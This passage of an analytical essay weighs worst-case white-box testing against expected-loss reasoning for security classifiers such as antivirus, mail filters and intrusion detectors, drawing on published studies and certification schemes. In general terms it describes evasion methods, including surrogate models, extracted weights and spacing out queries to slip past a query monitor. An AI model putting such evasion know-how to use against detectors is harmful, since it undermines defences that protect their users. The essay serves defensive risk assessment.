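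Random audits would fill some of this gap. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends that companies have people carefully label the inputs for a random sample of their model's predictions. If a share $p$ of all predictions are successful evasions, the chance that $n$ audits find none is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.1\%$ and $n=3{,}000$, that chance is about 5%, so a company that finds no evasions in 3,000 audits can be fairly confident that the share is below 0.1%. On a service that checks a million pages a day, this would still allow up to 1,000 evasions a day.

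### Few recorded incidents

Public records contain few computed attacks. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool a model.

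Eykholt and colleagues examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Criminals carried out only one of them. Starting in 2018, two fraudsters used photographs and a deepfake app to pass the face-recognition check in a Chinese tax system and then issued fake invoices. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million. The fraudsters modified a phone to send their own pictures in place of the camera's. They could keep trying without penalty and didn't need to know how the model worked.

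Researchers were responsible for the other three cases. One was the leak of scores from Proofpoint's email filter. In another, Kaspersky staff used verdicts from the company's malware detector to build a surrogate, then used the surrogate to evade the original. In the third, researchers found private code and passwords belonging to the face-recognition company Clearview AI on a misconfigured server. Only the Clearview leak would have given an attacker full knowledge of the model.

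Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, most of them from the same catalogue. They classified one, the Cylance bypass, as white-box evasion. Researchers found that bypass and reported it to the company.

These records probably undercount real attacks. A criminal whose malware gets through has no reason to publish the method, and the victim may never learn that an algorithm was involved. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported evasion attacks in practice. The records justify a low estimate for attacks with full knowledge of the classifier, but they are too incomplete to give a rate.

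### Commoner attacks that already work

Even a company that expects some computed attacks may have more urgent problems. On 22 July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI group at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why robustness to such attacks wasn't Sophos's first priority. He contrasted the simple malware detector researchers imagine with the complicated one a company runs.

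Battista Biggio, who helped set out the components of an attacker's knowledge, tended to agree. But he thought an automated search over realistic changes to a program could still find blind spots in a complex system. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why the company should prioritize this when its detectors already missed so many attacks that were more common.

Berlin argued that an attacker can easily compute one evasive file, but needs much more effort to build a tool that produces a varied stream of them with no obvious mark in common. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool.

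Suppose a company's detector misses 500 malicious files a month. Criminals have disguised 490 of them with packing, which uses readily available software to compress or scramble a program's contents, and have altered the other 10 with changes computed to evade the detector. A project that halves the number of packed files getting through stops 245 files a month, while one that blocks all the computed attacks stops 10. If the projects cost the same and the files do similar damage, the company should start with packing, even if a white-box test has shown that a computed attack could get every file through.

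The files may not do similar damage, though. Biggio answered that the changes in published attacks can be legitimate, such as adding a section to a program, which would make them harder to block. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos was worried about attacks at scale, whereas many research papers assume a subtle attacker. A spammer earns little from each post and has to send many, which gives the defender many examples to learn from. Someone trying to get into one bank may need only one file, so blocking the attack a few hours later wouldn't help.

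Attackers also change methods when the easy one stops working. If Sophos solved the packing problem, the criminals behind those 490 files would look for the next easiest method. Raff and colleagues, who are on the sceptical side, accept this. They expect attacks on the model to eventually take the least effort if a company improves only its ordinary security and its model's accuracy. They offer no data on how long that would take.

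It may take less time than it would have in 2022, because the work Berlin emphasised was mostly programming, and AI tools have probably made that faster since.

A vendor's priorities may also differ from its customers' interests. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine ransomware that gets past a detector and into a customer's computers. If the customer pays, it loses the ransom, while the vendor often loses very little because its contract protects it. The vendor may even earn a fee for helping with the recovery. A security company's low ranking of an attack is therefore only moderate evidence that its customers can safely ignore it.

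### Whether most companies need a robust model

Raff and colleagues go further than Sophos and argue that most applications of machine learning don't immediately need a robust model. Hardening usually makes a model less accurate, and they estimate that it can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That estimate may be far too high for some security products. The hardened Windows detector that Li and colleagues tested took only about four times as long to update as the undefended one.

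Raff and colleagues mainly argue that evasion by an attacker with full knowledge is unlikely. They class evasion as "realistic" when the attacker has limited knowledge and "impractical" when he has full knowledge, which for them includes the training data. Someone who has obtained all of that has probably broken into the company already and can do harm more directly. For example, an intruder who could secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings come from their own judgement and describe an average company.

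Eykholt and colleagues make a similar point about a 2023 attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has the detector's parameters and knows some or all of the access log. But hospital staff would normally have no access to the detector, and one week's log has about 82,500 entries. 30% of the log is about 24,700 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would learn of about 140 in a week. An attacker could get the rest with help from someone in the IT department, but that person could bypass the detector instead.

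The critics would rather protect the system around the model. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues drew on their evaluation of a widely deployed product to criticize the vast majority of academic work for studying neural networks in isolation. Raff and colleagues suggest making it harder to submit inputs, for instance by requiring a credit card to open an account, and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working.

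Eykholt and colleagues tested another option, watching for the long runs of similar queries that a query attack usually needs. Without monitoring, their attack fooled a hardened image classifier in all 100 trials, after 72 queries on average. When they added Blacklight, a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50, the attack succeeded in only 13 trials. Blacklight raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice recordings.

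The attacker can evade monitoring by hiding his queries among harmless ones. He succeeded almost every time when he sent more than 35 rounds of harmless images between attack rounds. He could also train a surrogate on the model's answers to innocent-looking queries and develop the attack offline. Eykholt and colleagues concede that monitoring only slows down an attacker who is probing the model, but they note that the extra queries take time and money and give the defender a chance to react.

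A survey by Grosse and colleagues gives the critics some support. They asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems, and found that researchers often assume too capable an attacker, for example by allowing too many queries. But they also found that all six attack types they studied, including evasion, were possible in practice. Because some attacks need few queries, they conclude that companies need defences.

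These arguments are about the average company, and they apply poorly to security classifiers. A spam filter, unlike many AI systems, has to read whatever strangers send. Attackers can sometimes gain full knowledge of a classifier without a break-in, as Raff and colleagues recognise in their discussion of Cylance. They call robust machine learning one of the only viable options in that case because home users can get the software. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

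Their argument about Proofpoint is less convincing. They conclude that the leak called for no particular remedy because the attack left other parts of the email filter untouched. Those parts still worked, but that doesn't mean they would have caught the altered emails.

### The effect on research

The critics also think worst-case standards have distorted research. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% used images, while 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. More than a quarter didn't mention costs. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks at two leading security conferences in 2023, but only four on defences. They blame reviewers who accept attacks with implausible assumptions and reject defences because some future attack might break them, sometimes without having one in mind.

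The reviewers have reason to be suspicious, because Tramèr and colleagues substantially weakened all 13 published defences they re-tested. Eykholt and colleagues agree that the field shouldn't publicise defences that give a false sense of security. They want reviewers to judge a defence against a realistic attacker that its designers have described precisely.

None of these critics wants researchers to stop studying fully informed attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues say research can appropriately assume perfect knowledge. They object to assuming by default that the attacker also has unlimited resources, which even a government lacks. Raff and colleagues value research on fully informed attackers because it reveals what models actually learn. Eykholt and colleagues accept that once an attacker has an evasive input ready to send, only a robust model will help.

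### Acting as if the worst case were certain

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) objects to worst-case reasoning itself. Writing about terrorism and public policy, he describes people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He argues that this considers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it unfairly requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible. It also rewards ignorance, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they fear.

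Schneier adds that worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument. For example, one engineer could insist on hardening a detector because a fully informed attacker might appear, while another could oppose it because the hardened detector might miss an ordinary virus that shuts down a hospital. Both disasters are possible, so the engineers can decide only by estimating how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

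These objections mostly don't apply to white-box testing, because the tester produces a file that gets past the classifier rather than only imagining a failure. Schneier's criticism does apply if the company then sets its budget as though someone were certain to send that file.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why evidence so rarely corrects such decisions. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will never suffer a successful attack. One attack is enough to prove that a system is outside $Y$, but no number of quiet years can prove that it is inside, because the attack may still be coming. Now let $X$ be the set of systems that have some protective measure. To call the measure necessary for security is to claim that

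$$Y \subseteq X.$$

Refuting this would require a system that is in $Y$ but not in $X$, and nobody can ever identify a member of $Y$. Herley mentions that he used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but someone who considers such passwords insecure can always answer that he has been lucky so far.

The claim that a detector must pass a white-box test to be secure is hard to disprove. If a detector fails the test and then runs for ten years without a known evasion, a supporter can still reply that attackers haven't tried yet or that nobody noticed when they succeeded.

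Herley worries that security measures pile up in practice, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing any. Companies also have no objective way to rank the measures they have. Following all of them may even be impossible. He notes that giving each of 100 accounts its own strong password would mean memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Requiring every detector to withstand a fully informed attacker might also be impossible, since no detector is known to do so in general.

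Stating the threat model answers part of this objection, because a single test can then refute a claim that a detector withstands the specified attacker. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends this approach for the whole field, suggesting that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do.

Herley himself proposes stating the conditions $C$ under which a measure should make a difference. If outcomes with and without the measure turn out about the same under those conditions,

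$$\text{Outcome}(X\mid C)\approx\text{Outcome}(\bar X\mid C),$$

then the claim that the measure helps is false. Here $\bar X$ stands for the systems without it. A tester can check this in the laboratory by running the same white-box attack against a hardened and an unhardened detector. The conditions have to be specific. Herley warns that a phrase like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so elastic that nobody could ever show that the condition had been met.

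A white-box laboratory result applies only if an attacker who knows everything about the classifier turns up. To justify spending money on hardening, a company also needs a prediction about real attacks, with a deadline. For example, it might predict that by the end of next year, at least 1% of the malware its audits find will contain changes whose only purpose is to fool the classifier. If the audits find less, the company can move the money elsewhere.

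It could also give the hardened detector to a random half of its customers and compare infections, but Herley points out that rare attacks make such comparisons difficult. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a trial with two million customers in each half would expect two victims a year in the unhardened half. If there were two victims in total, both would fall in that half a quarter of the time even if hardening had no effect. A company worried about rare but very damaging attacks would need many more customers or many years to learn whether hardening helps, and will usually have to decide before then.

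## Choosing the standard for a particular system

A company that has to decide before that evidence arrives can choose the detector whose worst result is least bad, a rule called minimax. Or it can estimate how often each kind of attack will happen and choose the detector with the lowest expected loss, meaning the least harm on average. The two rules can lead to different choices from the same test results.

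### An invented example

Suppose a company is choosing between two detectors that cost the same and block the same share of harmless files. The figures are invented.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks missed | 5% | 10% |
| Full-knowledge attacks missed | 95% | 40% |

Under the worst-case rule, the company compares only each detector's higher miss rate, 95% for A and 40% for B, and picks B. It would still pick B even if B missed 39% of ordinary attacks and nobody with full knowledge ever attacked, because the rule ignores how common each kind of attack is.

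To compare expected losses, the company also needs $q$, the share of attacks that come from attackers with full knowledge. The expected share of attacks missed is then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{A: } & 0.05(1-q)+0.95q = 0.05+0.90q,\\ \text{B: } & 0.10(1-q)+0.40q = 0.10+0.30q.\end{aligned}$$

A misses fewer attacks than B when $0.60q<0.05$, that is, when fully informed attackers make less than 8.3% of the attacks. If they make 20 of 1,000 attacks, A misses 68 and B misses 106. If they make 200, A misses 230 and B misses 160.

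The attacks may not do equal harm, since someone who goes to the trouble of getting a classifier's details probably has a valuable target. If a missed full-knowledge attack does $h$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, A is the better choice when

$$0.05(1-q)+0.95hq<0.10(1-q)+0.40hq,$$

which simplifies to

$$\frac{q}{1-q}<\frac{0.05}{0.55\,h}=\frac{1}{11h}.$$

With $h=10$, A is better only if $q$ is below 1/111, or about 0.9%. If 20 of 1,000 attacks come from fully informed attackers, A's misses do as much harm as 239 ordinary misses and B's do as much as 178, so the company should switch to B.

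In the formula, 0.05 is the extra share of ordinary attacks that B misses, and 0.55 is the extra share of full-knowledge attacks that A misses. A company can replace both with its own test results. For example, one hardened Windows detector that Li and colleagues tested missed 30% of unaltered malware, and PGD always evaded it. Another missed 42.5% of unaltered malware, and PGD got 12.1% of the rest past it, so it missed about 49.5% in total. If all misses do equal harm, the second detector is better only when fully informed attackers account for more than about 20% of attacks. This threshold is rough and may be too low, because PGD didn't have to produce working programs.

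### When nobody knows the share

The company may not need a precise estimate of $q$. If it is confident that the share is between 1% and 5%, A is better throughout that range when $h=1$, and B is when $h=10$.

The choice is harder if the range includes the break-even point. Suppose $h=1$ and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the share is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. Expected loss is linear in $q$, so only the average share matters. Here it is 7.6%, which narrowly favours A. A more cautious company could plan for a 30% share and choose B, which would then miss 19% of attacks, compared with 32% for A. This is also worst-case reasoning, but less extreme than the original rule because the company can use evidence to rule out some shares.

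Past attacks can help a company choose the standard. If it examines 35 randomly chosen attacks and none came from a fully informed attacker, it can be about 95% confident that such attackers account for less than 8.3% of attacks. To be equally confident that the share is below 0.9%, it would need to examine about 330 attacks and again find none. The sample has to include attacks that got through, and it is safest to count every doubtful case as a full-knowledge attack.

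Past attacks may still be a poor guide, because the share can depend on which detector the company chooses. Attackers have more reason to study a detector if doing so lets them succeed 95% of the time instead of 40%. Suppose the share would stay at 2% if the company used B. B would then miss 10.6% of all attacks, and A would be better only if the share under A stayed below 6.2%. The company therefore has to estimate what attackers will do after A has been in use for a while.

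Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that a designer first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to get the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a defence. They found that 57% of the papers they reviewed tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but these papers often left out human time and expertise. Product certifiers have a scoring system that includes both.

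### How certifiers grade an attack

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Evaluators receive the developer's design documents and, for some certificates, part of the implementation, such as source code. They use these to look for flaws, then rate each attack by what an outsider would need to carry it out.

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

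| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for details known to a few individuals |
| Access | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for a month or more, or at least 100 samples |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

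A total of 9 or less means that an attacker needs only "Basic" ability. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19) and "High" (20 to 24). A product submitted for certification against attackers of moderate ability fails if the evaluators find a successful attack that scores 19 or less.

The official example is a terminal that people unlock with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit can appear twice, and users can't choose runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case, the user picks only four digits, which leaves $10\times9\times8\times7-14=5{,}026$ possible numbers. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but it resets the count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without locking it, and will find the number in about 42 hours on average.

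The document gives this attack 1 point, because it takes more than a day but less than a week and requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. It also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which adds another point in the scoring table, so the total should arguably be 2. The product would fail at every level with either score.

The evaluators learned about the five-minute reset from the design documents, which helped them find the flaw. When they scored the flaw, they gave no points for knowledge of the product. An attacker could presumably discover the reset by trying a few numbers.

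An attack can be rated as harder than it was for the evaluators if it requires a secret that the developer gave them. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that sharing information with authorised evaluators doesn't change its secrecy rating, so an attack that depends on closely guarded details still gets difficulty points for obtaining them.

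Smartcard evaluators may also use "open samples", special versions of a product that let them run their own test software or switch off some protections. They then score the attack twice, once for an attacker without a sample and once for an attacker with one, adding up to 9 points to the second score for getting the sample. The lower total normally counts. But the evaluators rate the attack as impractical if it would be impractical without a sample, the sample isn't public, and the developer formally confirms that ordinary devices don't offer the same function.

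A white-box test of a classifier could work in much the same way. The tester uses the weights to find evasive files quickly, then estimates what someone without the weights would need to find them.

### Scoring attacks on a classifier

The scores below are invented, but they use the official points. They cover two attacks on a mail filter that runs on the company's servers and two on antivirus software that runs on customers' computers.

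| Factor | Mail filter, stolen weights | Mail filter, surrogate model | Antivirus, extracted weights | Antivirus, published tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **11** | **13** | **0** |

The mail filter's weights count for 11 points because only a few employees can see them. Extracting the antivirus weights takes time and expertise but no secret information. The easiest successful attack limits a product's rating, so the mail filter's 22-point attack hardly matters while an 11-point attack also works. For the same reason, hiding the weights more carefully wouldn't improve the filter's rating.

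The last column is for the case where someone has turned the antivirus attack into a tool that anyone can download and use within a day. ENISA accounts for this change by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, then adding the two scores. It assumes that the first attacker gives everyone else full instructions. ENISA acknowledges in a footnote that this is a worst case, because criminal groups may not want to help their rivals. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, using it again adds no points. Likewise, a file that evades one customer's antivirus software will evade every other customer's copy of the same version.

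A company with scores like these still has to estimate how often an attack will happen. According to the Common Criteria method, an attacker's motivation is hard to turn into a probability unless it is extremely high or low, and the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. A 22-point attack is harder than an 11-point attack, but the scores don't show whether it is two or a thousand times as rare.

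The method also suits classifiers badly because it treats an attack as either successful or unsuccessful. Both detectors in the invented example would fail because a full-knowledge attack gets past each of them, although one misses 95% of these attacks and the other 40%. Evaluators would first have to agree on a cut-off, such as counting an attack as successful if it gets at least 20% of malicious files through. The smartcard version partly accounts for attacks that work only some of the time by giving points for the number of cards the attacker uses up. This would help less with spam filters, because a spammer can use up thousands of messages at almost no cost.

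The method also leaves weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms out of the vulnerability analysis. This makes sense for a smartcard that uses a well-studied cipher. But in a security product that uses machine learning, the model may well be the weakest part, and a certificate that didn't cover it would be worth little.

Certification may also take too long for a model that changes often. ENISA expects the attack tests for a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months. A company that retrains its filter every month would replace the model before one tester had finished. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure chips and devices, lists similar problems in slides about connected products. These products get regular patches, whereas smartcards often can't be patched, and remote attacks matter much more for them than physical ones. GlobalPlatform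 also says that smartcard ratings don't really consider attacks with several parts, although an attacker often has to get past several parts of a security product.

### What NIST says about the attacker's knowledge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a position between the two sides. Its guide to attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), says that white-box attacks rely on "very strong assumptions" and that the main reasons to study them are to test a system against worst-case attackers and to evaluate defences. It calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because they need no knowledge of the system and use only the access that ordinary users have.

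NIST also wants researchers to test new defences against strong adaptive attacks. That supports running a white-box test, but it doesn't determine how much a company should spend in response to the result. NIST's guide makes no recommendation about acceptable risk because this depends on the application.

NIST's categories can be misleading for security products. Its white-box attacker has both the model and the training data, while an attacker who knows the parameters but not the data is "gray-box". The researchers who extracted Chrome's phishing model from memory would be gray-box attackers, but they could still compute exact gradients, because that requires only the model. A company that rules out white-box attacks because nobody can get its training data may therefore overlook attackers who need only the model.

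### Conditions that favour each standard

The worst-case standard makes most sense when $q$ or $h$ is likely to be high, or when the company can't estimate them. Putting the model on customers' computers raises $q$, because attackers with enough time and skill can extract it. Slow updates also raise $q$, because an extracted model stays useful for longer and tools based on it have more time to spread. Determined attackers may carry out even a 22-point attack if the target is valuable enough.

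Irreversible harm raises $h$. A user can delete a spam message, but a company can't make thieves forget the documents they stole.

The choice also depends on whether anything else can stop an attack that the classifier misses. Suppose $h=10$ and a second check stops 90% of the full-knowledge attacks that get past the classifier, but none of the ordinary ones. The break-even share then rises from 0.9% back to 8.3%. If the second check stops 90% of both kinds, the total harm falls but the break-even share stays at 0.9%, because both sides of the formula shrink by the same factor. The company should measure the 90% in a test where the attacker also knows about the second check.

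Expected loss is a better guide than worst-case white-box evaluation when the model stays on a server, the company can replace it quickly, each miss does limited and reversible harm, and attackers need to succeed many times to make a profit. The same is true when hardening the classifier would make it miss many more ordinary attacks.

### Four systems

**Endpoint antivirus**, the antivirus software on people's own computers, meets most of the conditions for the worst-case standard. Attackers can reverse-engineer the model, as Skylight did with Cylance's, and ransomware can destroy files permanently. Signatures and behaviour monitoring provide further checks, but attackers can also study whatever parts of them run on the customer's computer. The main argument against using the standard is that the software can be updated quickly, though updates help less if the same weakness survives them.

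The vendor should therefore run a white-box test on the whole installed product and use the result to choose between detectors that perform about equally well on ordinary malware. It shouldn't accept a much weaker detector for home users just because it resists full-knowledge attacks. The two detectors from Li and colleagues differed by 12.5 percentage points on unaltered malware, which is probably too much to give up for customers who mostly face mass-produced attacks. A bank that expects criminals to tailor an attack to it might reasonably choose the more resistant detector.

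A **cloud mail filter** runs on the company's servers, so attackers are more likely to use a surrogate model or send test messages to their own accounts than to steal the model's weights. The company can still use a white-box test to find weaknesses, then choose between repairs by testing them against limited-knowledge attackers, as Google did for Gmail. Expected loss is the better rule for most customers, who receive a lot of ordinary spam and phishing.

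That changes if the company ships the same model in another product. Smartcard evaluators have to consider "sibling products", which share features with the product under test but may have fewer protections. If attackers could use a sibling in place of an open sample, the evaluators change the score. A mail company should check whether a desktop program or public download contains its filter's model. It may also need a stricter filter for customers such as journalists or government officials, because one successful phishing message to them can do far more harm than usual.

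The worst-case standard is hardest to justify for a **social network's spam system**. Spammers need to send many posts, which gives the first three layers of Facebook's system many chances to catch them before the last layer examines the content. The layers also share information. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that if an account looks suspicious, but not enough to block, the system may reduce the number of actions the account can take. A spammer who had every parameter of the content classifier would still have to get past these other defenses, and the company could remove the posts afterwards.

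The last layer also looks for hate speech, nudity and gun sales, which real people post from their own accounts. The earlier layers do little to stop someone who posts once but otherwise behaves normally. Most of these users probably won't compute a gradient, but they may copy a misspelling or image trick from someone else. The company should test the content classifier against these tricks first, and save its strictest tests for content that could cause serious harm in a single post.

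A company that chooses expected loss should also record which attackers it has decided not to defend against. Hall and colleagues point out that a threat model is useful for stating both what a system protects against and what it doesn't. If someone later steals the content classifier's weights, staff will know from this record that nobody expected it to withstand an attacker who has them.

**Intrusion detection at a power plant** is the clearest case for the worst-case standard. The likely attackers are few, patient and possibly backed by a government, and they could damage equipment or put lives at risk. Operators may also have to wait months for a safe time to update the software. If a missed attack by a fully informed attacker does 1,000 times the harm of a missed ordinary one, detector A from the invented example is better only when fewer than about one attack in 11,000 is fully informed,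 and no plant is attacked often enough to check whether that is true.

The black-box attacks that NIST calls most practical would also be hard to carry out here. Apruzzese and colleagues call this kind of detector "invisible" because people whose traffic it examines may not know whether, when or why it reacted. Each test risks alerting the staff. A determined attacker would have good reason to buy the same product and prepare on his own copy, though he might still not know what the plant's normal traffic looks like.

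The plant's test has to include new kinds of attack as well as altered versions of known ones. Zaro's detectors did much worse against unfamiliar attacks, and an attacker with months to prepare may well invent one. Even detector B, the choice under the worst-case rule, would miss 40% of full-knowledge attacks. A plant that can't tolerate that should spend much of its money on protections that work when the detector fails, such as separating the control network from the office network and installing safety equipment that can shut down a turbine without relying on either network.
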